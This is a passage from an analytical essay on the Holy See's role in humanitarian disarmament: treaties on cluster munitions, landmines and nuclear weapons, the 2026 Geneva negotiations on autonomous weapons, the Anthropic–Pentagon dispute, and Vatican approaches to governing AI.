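The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions, by the end of 2023, and none is known to have used the weapons since joining. States outside the treaty have used them heavily. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*,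 reported new threats of procurement and proliferation in the following year. In October 2025 the Holy See (2025) called for an urgent stop to the use of explosive weapons, "including cluster munitions", in populated areas. This request is narrower than the treaty's ban, but governments could meet it without joining.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, harvests and hospitals. The Holy See's paper for the last conference, in Vienna, argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly then called a negotiating conference that could decide by vote. On 7 July 2017 that conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Holy See, which cannot vote in the Assembly, could vote at the conference. It voted for the treaty and ratified it on the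 first possible day.

The treaty bans its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another state's. Seventy states, none of them a nuclear power, have ratified it, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

A mine treaty without Russia still removes mines from other countries' arsenals, but the nuclear ban has so far bound only states that had no warheads to destroy. Holy See diplomats have praised the nuclear ban, calling it "a beacon of hope and progress" in one statement to the UN. In §194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, however, Leo XIV admits that it risks remaining "largely symbolic".

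### How the teaching on deterrence changed

The Holy See did not always condemn the possession of nuclear weapons. In June 1982, during the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, John Paul II sent a message to a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. He wrote that in current conditions deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" if it rested on a balance of forces and served as a step toward progressive disarmament, but that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum.

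His permission therefore depended on what governments did next. The American bishops made the condition more explicit in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, which gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. In 2005 the Holy See's observer at the UN, Archbishop Celestino Migliore, told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the Holy See had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure.

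Francis withdrew the permission on 10 November 2017, four months after the vote on the ban treaty. He told a Vatican symposium that the threat to use nuclear weapons and their "very possession" were to be "firmly condemned". His reasons included the humanitarian effects of using them and the risk of an accidental detonation. In Hiroshima two years later, he said that possessing nuclear weapons was immoral.

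On one reading, the principle stayed the same and the facts changed. John Paul II had tolerated deterrence as a step toward disarmament, and that tolerance lapsed when the nuclear powers decided to keep their weapons indefinitely. A defender of deterrence could reply that the condition of progressive disarmament was largely met, since the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although reductions have stalled and several countries are building again.

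The other possibility is that the principle changed too, and the Holy See now thinks possession is wrong in itself. Archbishop Balestrero's July 2024 speech, published by Pax Christi USA, supports this. He quoted Francis on the "immorality of manufacturing and possessing nuclear weapons" and said that arsenals "inherently bear active disposition for use". If so, a country that keeps the weapons is already prepared to commit the crime of using them, even if it sincerely hopes it never will.

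The difference matters for a country that has destroyed half its warheads and plans to destroy the rest. Under John Paul II's test, it could keep the remaining warheads for a while in good conscience, but if possession is wrong in itself, it is still doing wrong and must disarm as quickly as it can. As a practical compromise, the ban treaty lets a nuclear power join before it has disarmed, provided that it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and follows a binding timetable for eliminating them.

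Either way, the Holy See's provisional judgement on nuclear weapons became absolute after 35 years, without any pope announcing that his predecessor had been mistaken. Autonomous weapons had no such period of tolerance, and within two years of first raising the subject, the Holy See asked states to prohibit them. Governments that want only a temporary moratorium might nevertheless take note of the nuclear case, since the Holy See's moral judgement of a weapon can become stricter while they are still negotiating.

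### The nuclear conferences of 2026

The Holy See also belongs to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes five of the nuclear powers and obliges them, under Article VI, to pursue disarmament in good faith. At the treaty's review conference in New York on 29 April, the Holy See (2026) said that reliance on deterrence risks entrenching an approach that is "already strategically and morally questionable". That is much weaker than "immoral", the word Balestrero had used at a preparatory meeting for the same conference, so the presence of the nuclear powers does not explain the softer wording.

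One adjective does not show that the Holy See has retreated. Christian, in *Holy See tells nations at UN to end threat of nuclear weapons*, reported a firm statement by Archbishop Caccia in September 2025, some months after Leo's election. Two days after its April speech, the Holy See (2026) called on all remaining states to join the ban treaty, which forbids possession outright, and described the ban as "complementary" to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that later speech, it also said that handing nuclear decisions to automated systems raises "profound ethical and security concerns", and it supported efforts to prohibit and regulate such uses of AI.

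The conference closed on 22 May without agreeing on a final document, according to Pax Christi International's *Growing concerns after the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

The ban treaty held its own first review conference from 30 November to 4 December. On the opening day, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the UN, applied Leo's warning against a "culture of power" to nuclear weapons. Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026) describes this culture as a mindset that puts military might and domination ahead of the common good. El-Kassis also said that AI in nuclear command systems leaves less time for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", the standard the Holy See had just proposed in Geneva for autonomous weapons.

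Deterrence assumes that each side calculates rationally, behaves predictably and can check what the other is doing. El-Kassis's more original argument was that fast and opaque software undermines all these assumptions. Unlike Francis's condemnation, this is an argument that people who accept deterrence in principle can take seriously. But they could answer it by keeping the weapons and excluding AI from the command systems.

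The parties ended by adopting a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach than at the May conference because the states with nuclear weapons were not there. The parties can also help victims without those states.

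### Stigma as a means of enforcement

The bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons came about in much the same way. Doctors and relief workers documented what the weapon did to people. Churches and campaigners condemned the weapon itself, not only its misuse. A few medium-sized countries then organised talks among governments willing to give it up, outside any forum where one objection could block an agreement. The laser ban didn't need separate talks because no party to the Convention objected. Campaigners have suggested taking autonomous weapons to another forum too.

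Treaties negotiated outside a consensus forum are stronger, but the countries that most want the weapon usually don't take part. Supporters of these treaties therefore rely on stigma, the damage to a country's reputation from using a weapon that most others consider shameful. Stigma can also affect companies and allies. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and some investors refused to hold its shares.

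American policy on mines is probably the best evidence that stigma works. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for more than two decades it behaved almost as if it had. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than any other country to clear them. It had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint. American forces also had little use for mines in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they were mostly trying to hold towns and protect roads.

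The restraint ended when circumstances changed. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send the mines to Ukraine, which, according to Landmine Monitor, seemingly reversed the export moratorium. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use and let commanders decide where and when to lay self-deactivating mines. The moratorium had lasted 32 years, longer than many treaties, but the government had imposed it on itself and could end it without anyone else's consent.

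### Withdrawals from the mine treaty

Parties can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and said that its invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Abramson says no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals. The remaining parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the word was too weak.

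The treaty allows a state to leave on six months' notice, but a state at war must wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. According to UN News (2025), the editor of Landmine Monitor's ban policy section also disputed Ukraine's legal argument, and the survey found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

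These rules restrict a country that has already been invaded more than one that expects to be. Finland and Poland could leave lawfully because they were at peace, and they left because they feared a war in which they would want the mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same exit clause would have the same weakness. Negotiators could require several years' notice, but cautious governments might then refuse to join.

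In October 2025 the Holy See said that five governments' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty were "of grave concern", but it did not discuss their security reasons. At the treaty parties' meeting that December, some delegations acknowledged those reasons, while others denied that the military value of mines could justify the harm they cause. The second view is the more natural one for the Holy See, but it is a claim about warfare that Finnish generals, who have a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia to defend, do not believe.

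The years of membership still made a difference, because Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines under the treaty and did not get them back by leaving. Both countries and Lithuania now plan to start producing mines, which takes time and money and invites protest. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give much less protection of this kind, because an army that kept its drones and deleted the software that picks targets could restore it in an afternoon.

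## The Geneva negotiations and the decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the Convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. The Holy See had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026 and a moratorium until states concluded one, but got neither.

### The expert group's draft

In 2019, five years into the Geneva talks, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people stay responsible for decisions to use them. At the December 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to negotiate binding rules, but there was no consensus.

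In 2023 the parties told the Group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, used proposals from its first session of 2024 to write a single draft. He presented it at the second session that year, and delegations revised it until September 2026. The November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon that operates without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This wording sounds close to what the Holy See wants, but a government could argue that in some contexts a commander need only set limits before launch.

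Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries in favor. A year later, Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted more than 70.

### The final report of September 2026

The Group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026. Some accounts give 3 September, the date of the last revised draft in UNODA's list of documents. On the Friday it was still doubtful that there would be a report, because the United States and Russia opposed parts of the text, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

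The two governments got much of what they wanted that day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes nearly 15 hours of closed-door revisions, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article on the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

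The table compares what the chair and several delegations said the report contains with what it omits or leaves unsettled.

| Subject | In the report | Removed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | Open to later revision |
| Prohibitions | Those tied to humanitarian law | The chair listed no separate ban on targeting people |
| Human control | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly | Human review of targets that AI has identified |
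| Predictability | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects | A requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" |
| Ethics | Nothing that delegations mentioned | A requirement to take ethical considerations into account |
| Legal review | Each state reviews weapons under its own obligations | When to review a system that someone has modified |
| Accountability | Measures to keep people responsible | How to apply them in practice |

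The word "indirectly" means that the Harpy's crew would probably meet the standard, since a commander who sets a search area and a target profile exercises indirect control. The deleted requirement to review targets would have been much harder to meet, because nobody reviews the particular radar that a Harpy picks.

The sentence on ethics was probably the Holy See's worst loss. Its 2021 working paper had been about turning ethical concerns into rules, and few other delegations had argued so consistently that complying with the law is not enough.

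Delegations gave their verdicts a week later at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said the report confirmed the two-tier approach. Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted "very important gaps". The United States praised the Group for agreeing on a definition and for explaining how control relates to human judgment.

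The report is not legally binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the Group's last day, Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text does not require constant human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also said that the Group's work should not serve as a step toward a binding instrument, which most other governments hoped it would be.

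### Proposals for a treaty mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious joint proposal. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol before the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven countries listed no prohibitions and asked only that negotiators build on the September report, perhaps because a dispute over the content could have blocked the mandate.

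Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. His draft allowed fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both plans called for a protocol, which would have been binding.

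Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more annual sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how armies apply the law. Some of this would be useful to treaty negotiators too, but without a deadline or a commitment to a treaty, the experts' work could continue indefinitely.

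### The conference of 16 to 21 November

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other parties continued in informal meetings, which Russia's objection could not block. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel among the other governments that resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol.

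According to Løvold, a clear majority initially supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By midweek 98 states had backed a binding instrument, by Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On Wednesday the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

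The text then weakened. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a proposal appeared for a "framework protocol", which would mainly spell out existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Supporters of a treaty next offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. They first proposed that states presume it would be a protocol, but later dropped that presumption.

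At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal at half past four.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way because they feared going home with nothing. That fear was reasonable, because if the conference had failed completely, the Group would have had no mandate in 2027.

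### What the parties agreed to do

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward and a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) presents that statement alongside a much less favourable Swissinfo report. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

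The verb "elaborate" is less of a defeat than it sounds, because a mandate with that wording can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia itself, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The important difference is that the cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, while the Geneva group has to produce "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

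The parties moved forward slightly from 2023, when they asked only for elements of an instrument. They now have to write the instrument itself, and the experts must report in 2028. But Russia or the United States can still refuse to make it binding then. The decision also includes no moratorium, so armies can keep buying and using these weapons in the meantime.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he judges the mandate more harshly than Switzerland does. But his account of how the wording changed is the most detailed available, and it agrees with the news reports on the main events.

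### The case against new law

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further prohibitions or restrictions. It accepts that human control helps armies comply with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This position is coherent, because an indiscriminate attack by an autonomous weapon is already illegal without a new treaty.

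Austria replied at the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The 2026 report shows how far those interpretations could differ, since two armies could both claim "indirect" control while one supervises its drones for ten minutes and the other for ten days. A treaty could set a limit that the general rules lack.

The Holy See can accept Russia's premise and still disagree. A drone that hunts and kills an enemy soldier, who is a lawful target, may break no existing rule. The Holy See thinks such a killing is wrong anyway, so it sees a gap in the law even if every army obeys the rules. Governments that share only the legal concern could accept clearer rules on control without agreeing that such a killing is wrong even when it is lawful.

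Russia also told the meeting that autonomous weapons offer big advantages and can reduce harm. This is Arkin's argument, and it may be true of some weapons. It is a good reason to regulate the weapons instead of banning them all, as most supporters of a treaty now propose. It is a weaker argument against a rule on reliability. A government that defends these weapons for their precision should find it easy to promise that they will be predictable and reliable, yet Russia and the United States removed those two words. They may have worried that lawyers would turn the words into a technical standard that no learning system could meet, but if so, the claim about precision needs more support.

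A more serious problem is that rivals may not comply, since an army can make a drone autonomous by changing only its software. Türkiye insisted in September that the report should not require states to share source code or training data, without which inspectors would have little to check. A country that obeyed the treaty might not discover that its enemy had broken it until they were at war.

A treaty without inspectors can still restrict behaviour that leaves evidence. Investigators who examine enough strikes can often tell whether an army is using weapons that find and attack people on their own, much as they identify cluster munitions from the fragments. They could not do this reliably for a single strike, so a government would have to accept some undetected cheating. Campaigners can also point out that armies have kept to the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, but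 this is a weaker argument because those lasers had little military value.

For years opponents could say that states should not ban something they could not describe, but that argument has become weaker. The United States itself said in September that an agreed description had "long eluded us" and that the Group now had one. The description still leaves hard cases, as legal definitions usually do, and Türkiye says it is open to change, but it is specific enough to start negotiations.

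India raised a different worry, that rules could stigmatize technologies with legitimate uses and hold back research. It also said that countries face different security conditions, a real concern for India, which has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The software that lets a drone recognize a tank is close to the software that lets a car recognize a lorry, and a treaty that restricted development would need to distinguish between them. A treaty that restricted only use would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would let armies perfect the weapons and keep them ready.

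The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports how António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric answered calls for more time. They said in August that the gap between what the technology can do and what the rules cover had widened since their first joint appeal in 2023. Delay therefore makes a ban harder to agree on, because each year more armies will own weapons they would have to give up.

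### Votes in the General Assembly

The Geneva negotiations give a misleading picture of where governments stand, because one country's objection can block a proposal that a hundred others support. In the UN General Assembly in New York, states vote and no country has a veto.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
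| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The First Committee handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly votes on the committee's drafts, usually in December, but the resolutions are not legally binding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York, which took place the following May. The 2026 draft went further and called on the Convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Løvold.

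The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the 2025 resolution, after Donald Trump had returned to office. This change of position matters more to the talks than any other, because Russia had opposed the resolutions from the start, and an American government that wanted a treaty could have left Russia nearly alone in Geneva.

The 163 votes are weaker evidence of support for a ban than campaigners sometimes suggest, because the resolution mentioned an instrument without saying that it must be binding. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye did not vote against it, yet three weeks later European diplomats counted all four among the governments that resisted binding rules. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted at the conference are a better measure of firm support among the parties. Campaigners also cite 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty,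 but some of these are outside the Convention.

### A treaty outside the Convention

Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and hold their own conference, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could call one, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either way, no single government could block the text.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty that failed to win consensus elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could try the same if Russia or the United States blocks a finished draft in 2028.

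Another option, raised by Panama, is to use Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, call a conference on a new protocol. This would stop a state from vetoing the start of talks, but a state might still be able to block the final text, because the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus.

The main objection to leaving is that the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay away. South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums and wanted every major state in the process. India and Russia, which are content with slow talks, predictably said much the same. South Africa's agreement with them about the forum is more telling, because South Africa wants a negotiating mandate and helped lead the mine treaty out of the consensus system in 1996 and 1997.

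A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still set a standard that companies and banks might follow even where governments did not. Its members would also have to decide whether to fight beside allies who use the weapons. But the treaty could do little about the war in Ukraine or a future war over Taiwan, the conflicts that most worry supporters of a treaty.

The November decision has probably made a treaty outside the Convention less likely before 2028, because a cautious government can now say that the experts are writing an instrument and deserve a chance to finish it. In 2006, by contrast, the Convention's parties refused to negotiate on cluster munitions, so Norway could say that the Geneva process had failed.

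### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The American position in Geneva fits a wider policy of bringing AI into the armed forces faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for an "AI-first" military and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, but the Pentagon had published no new version by late September, according to 谭. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

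Some of the provisions American diplomats deleted from the Geneva text resemble requirements already in the 2023 directive, including the use of human judgment to check what autonomous and semi-autonomous systems do. American officers had worked under the directive for more than three years, so it is hard to argue that the same safeguards would be unworkable in an international text. The government may simply prefer to keep such rules where it can change them.

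Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a limit of its own. In July 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted these exceptions removed and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

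Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. This argument from incapacity fails once the machines improve, while the Holy See's objection would remain. Amodei and the Holy See agreed about what the Pentagon should not do in 2026, but on Amodei's reasoning Anthropic might one day supply the weapons that Leo XIV condemns.

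The Pentagon also had a serious argument. It said it would follow the law and that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations an elected government may carry out. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still be uneasy if a supplier's terms of service settled questions of war. The treaty the Holy See prefers has an advantage here, because governments would set the limit publicly and it would apply to every supplier.

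When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed up to six months for the phase-out. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Some Catholic thinkers sided with the company, arguing that the Pentagon's demands violated human dignity.

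OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Under the contract, the military will not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on the Pentagon's policy directive, which Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

A company can refuse without waiting for 127 governments to agree, and Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing. But the Pentagon could turn to another supplier the same day, and many autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, do not need a large AI model, so no AI company has to approve them.

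### What influence the Holy See has had

The Holy See can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and presidents and prime ministers listen to a pope even when they disagree with him. Francis put his case against autonomous weapons to the G7 leaders in 2024, which few campaigners could have done. The Holy See can also make a cause more respectable. Before the November conference, Leo backed the Red Cross's request for binding rules within a year, according to Stanciuc, and press reports named him alongside the UN Secretary-General. That makes it harder to dismiss the treaty as an activists' project.

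As a party to the Convention, the Holy See can also block a consensus, but this does not help it get new law, because blocking a weak mandate would have left no mandate at all. The Holy See has no weapons to give up in return for other countries giving up theirs, and it cannot offer trade or military protection. It was not one of the seven countries that proposed a negotiating mandate, although it had been in the core group that organised the talks on cluster munitions.

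About 1.4 billion Catholics could in principle press their governments, but public opinion does not seem to be the main obstacle. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported one to control AI weapons, and Løvold reports similarly strong support in France and Germany. Britain resisted binding rules anyway. The Church would help more if it persuaded voters to change their vote over the issue, but nobody has shown that it has done so.

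Six of the seven sponsors, all except New Zealand, have large Catholic populations, but the Holy See's influence may not explain their sponsorship. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had organised earlier disarmament treaties together, and Austria led the General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. Heavily Catholic countries also do not always follow the Holy See on disarmament. Poland left the mine treaty in February 2026, four months after the Holy See had called such withdrawals a grave concern.

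The timing doesn't suggest the Holy See had much influence either. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, two years before the Holy See explicitly did. Leo made his October 2026 appeal the day after the First Committee had voted, and the Holy See's detailed working paper is dated the day before the conference was due to end. The clearest change by a major power was away from the Holy See's position. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time in autumn 2025, a few months after an American became pope in May.

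No government is known to have said that it changed its position on autonomous weapons because of the Holy See. Such influence is hard to detect, since a minister whom a bishop persuaded in private may never mention it. Some governments may have joined the majority earlier or held out longer because of the Church. But the evidence supports only the claim that the Holy See helped keep a moral objection in view while other governments did most of the diplomatic work.

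The Holy See has done more in other disputes. In December 1978 Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands at the southern tip of South America. John Paul II sent a cardinal to mediate, both governments accepted him, and they signed a treaty in 1984. Both governments wanted to avoid war without appearing to surrender, and trusted the pope to give them a way to do it. Neither Russia nor the United States is known to have asked for that kind of help with autonomous weapons, and both left Geneva with a mandate they could accept.

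## How the Holy See would govern AI in general

For AI other than weapons, the Holy See has asked for rules instead of a ban. In 2020 it invited companies to sign voluntary principles. By 2026 it wanted binding law, independent oversight and, where necessary, slower development.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed a short declaration with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*. The declaration, the Academy's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Engineers were to apply them from the start of each algorithm's development, an approach the signatories called "algor-ethics".

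The Rome Call considered legal regulation indispensable only "in some cases", and gave facial recognition as an example of a technology that needed new rules. According to the Rome Call website, organisations that endorse the Call must make concrete commitments, promote the principles and report on what they have done. A company therefore writes its own commitments and reports on its own progress. The principles are also general enough to be easy to satisfy. A bank could publish a page about how its credit software works and claim to be transparent, even if a rejected applicant learned nothing from it.

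The wording has since become stricter. In 2020 the signatories asked those who design and deploy AI to "proceed with responsibility and transparency". Rome Call's *The Call* states that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". Everyone involved could meet the older wording by acting conscientiously, without anyone having to answer for the result.

More organisations and religious leaders signed later. According to the Holy See Press Office (2024), participants at a July 2024 meeting in Hiroshima added a text on generative AI, which produces writing and images, and described the technology's governance as an "ongoing and iterative process". The addition still created no legal duty.

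The Call does not mention weapons, although by the time the Academy signed it, the Holy See had been asking states to prohibit autonomous weapons for almost five years. Microsoft, which then had a contract to develop combat headsets for the US Army, could sign without giving it up. So from the beginning, the Holy See sought a ban on autonomous weapons but softer rules for all other AI.

### Francis's request for a treaty on AI

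Less than four years later, Pope Francis no longer thought good intentions were enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he wrote that people could not simply presume that developers would act ethically (Francis, 2023). He wanted official bodies to examine the ethical problems and protect the rights of anyone who uses AI or is affected by its results. He also urged states to adopt a "binding international treaty" on how people develop and use AI.

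Francis said AI might soon determine who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and which convicts are likely to reoffend. He warned that systemic errors "can easily multiply". An applicant turned down by one prejudiced bank clerk can try another bank, but that won't help if every bank uses the same biased software.

Archbishop Gallagher, a Vatican diplomat, had requested a pause on autonomous weapons that September, but in the same message Francis asked only for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He called for a ban six months later, at the G7.

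States have since written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it could not replace the weapons treaty the Holy See wants.

### The doctrinal note of 2025

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments issued with Francis's approval, provides the general theory behind these requests. It treats AI as a product of human intelligence and holds that people can direct it to good or bad ends. To judge an application, people must look at its purpose, the means it uses and the view of the human person its designers built into it (§§40–42). Only people are moral agents, so someone must be accountable "at each stage of the decision-making process" (§44).

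*Antiqua et Nova* applies this differently to different uses of AI. It says decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI" (§74). On social scoring, which ranks people by their characteristics or past behaviour, it quotes Francis's milder advice to be "cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms" (§94). It calls surveillance unjustifiable if the aim is to exploit people or restrict their freedom, and asks regulators to watch for overreach (§93). It repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons (§100).

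In general, the note recommends evaluating each application of AI in its context and responding as its effects become clearer (§110). The response should follow subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should not take over what families, local bodies or other smaller groups can do themselves. The Holy See took almost the opposite approach to autonomous weapons, which it asked states to prohibit in advance. The note's main text also does not repeat Francis's request for a treaty, so the Holy See's demands did not become stricter with every document.

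### Vatican City's own AI rules

Vatican City State, the pope's territory, adopted AI rules in December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) binds the state's administration, its courts and the companies that work for it. CNA's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025) notes that the rules do not cover the whole Roman Curia, the departments through which the pope governs the Church.

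Article 4 of the decree prohibits seven kinds of AI use, including subliminal manipulation that is likely to harm people and uses that exclude people with disabilities. Another clause forbids uses whose aims conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church. This clause protects the institution more than the public. Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames (2025) compare the decree with European Union law and emphasise its unusual place in a theocratic legal system.

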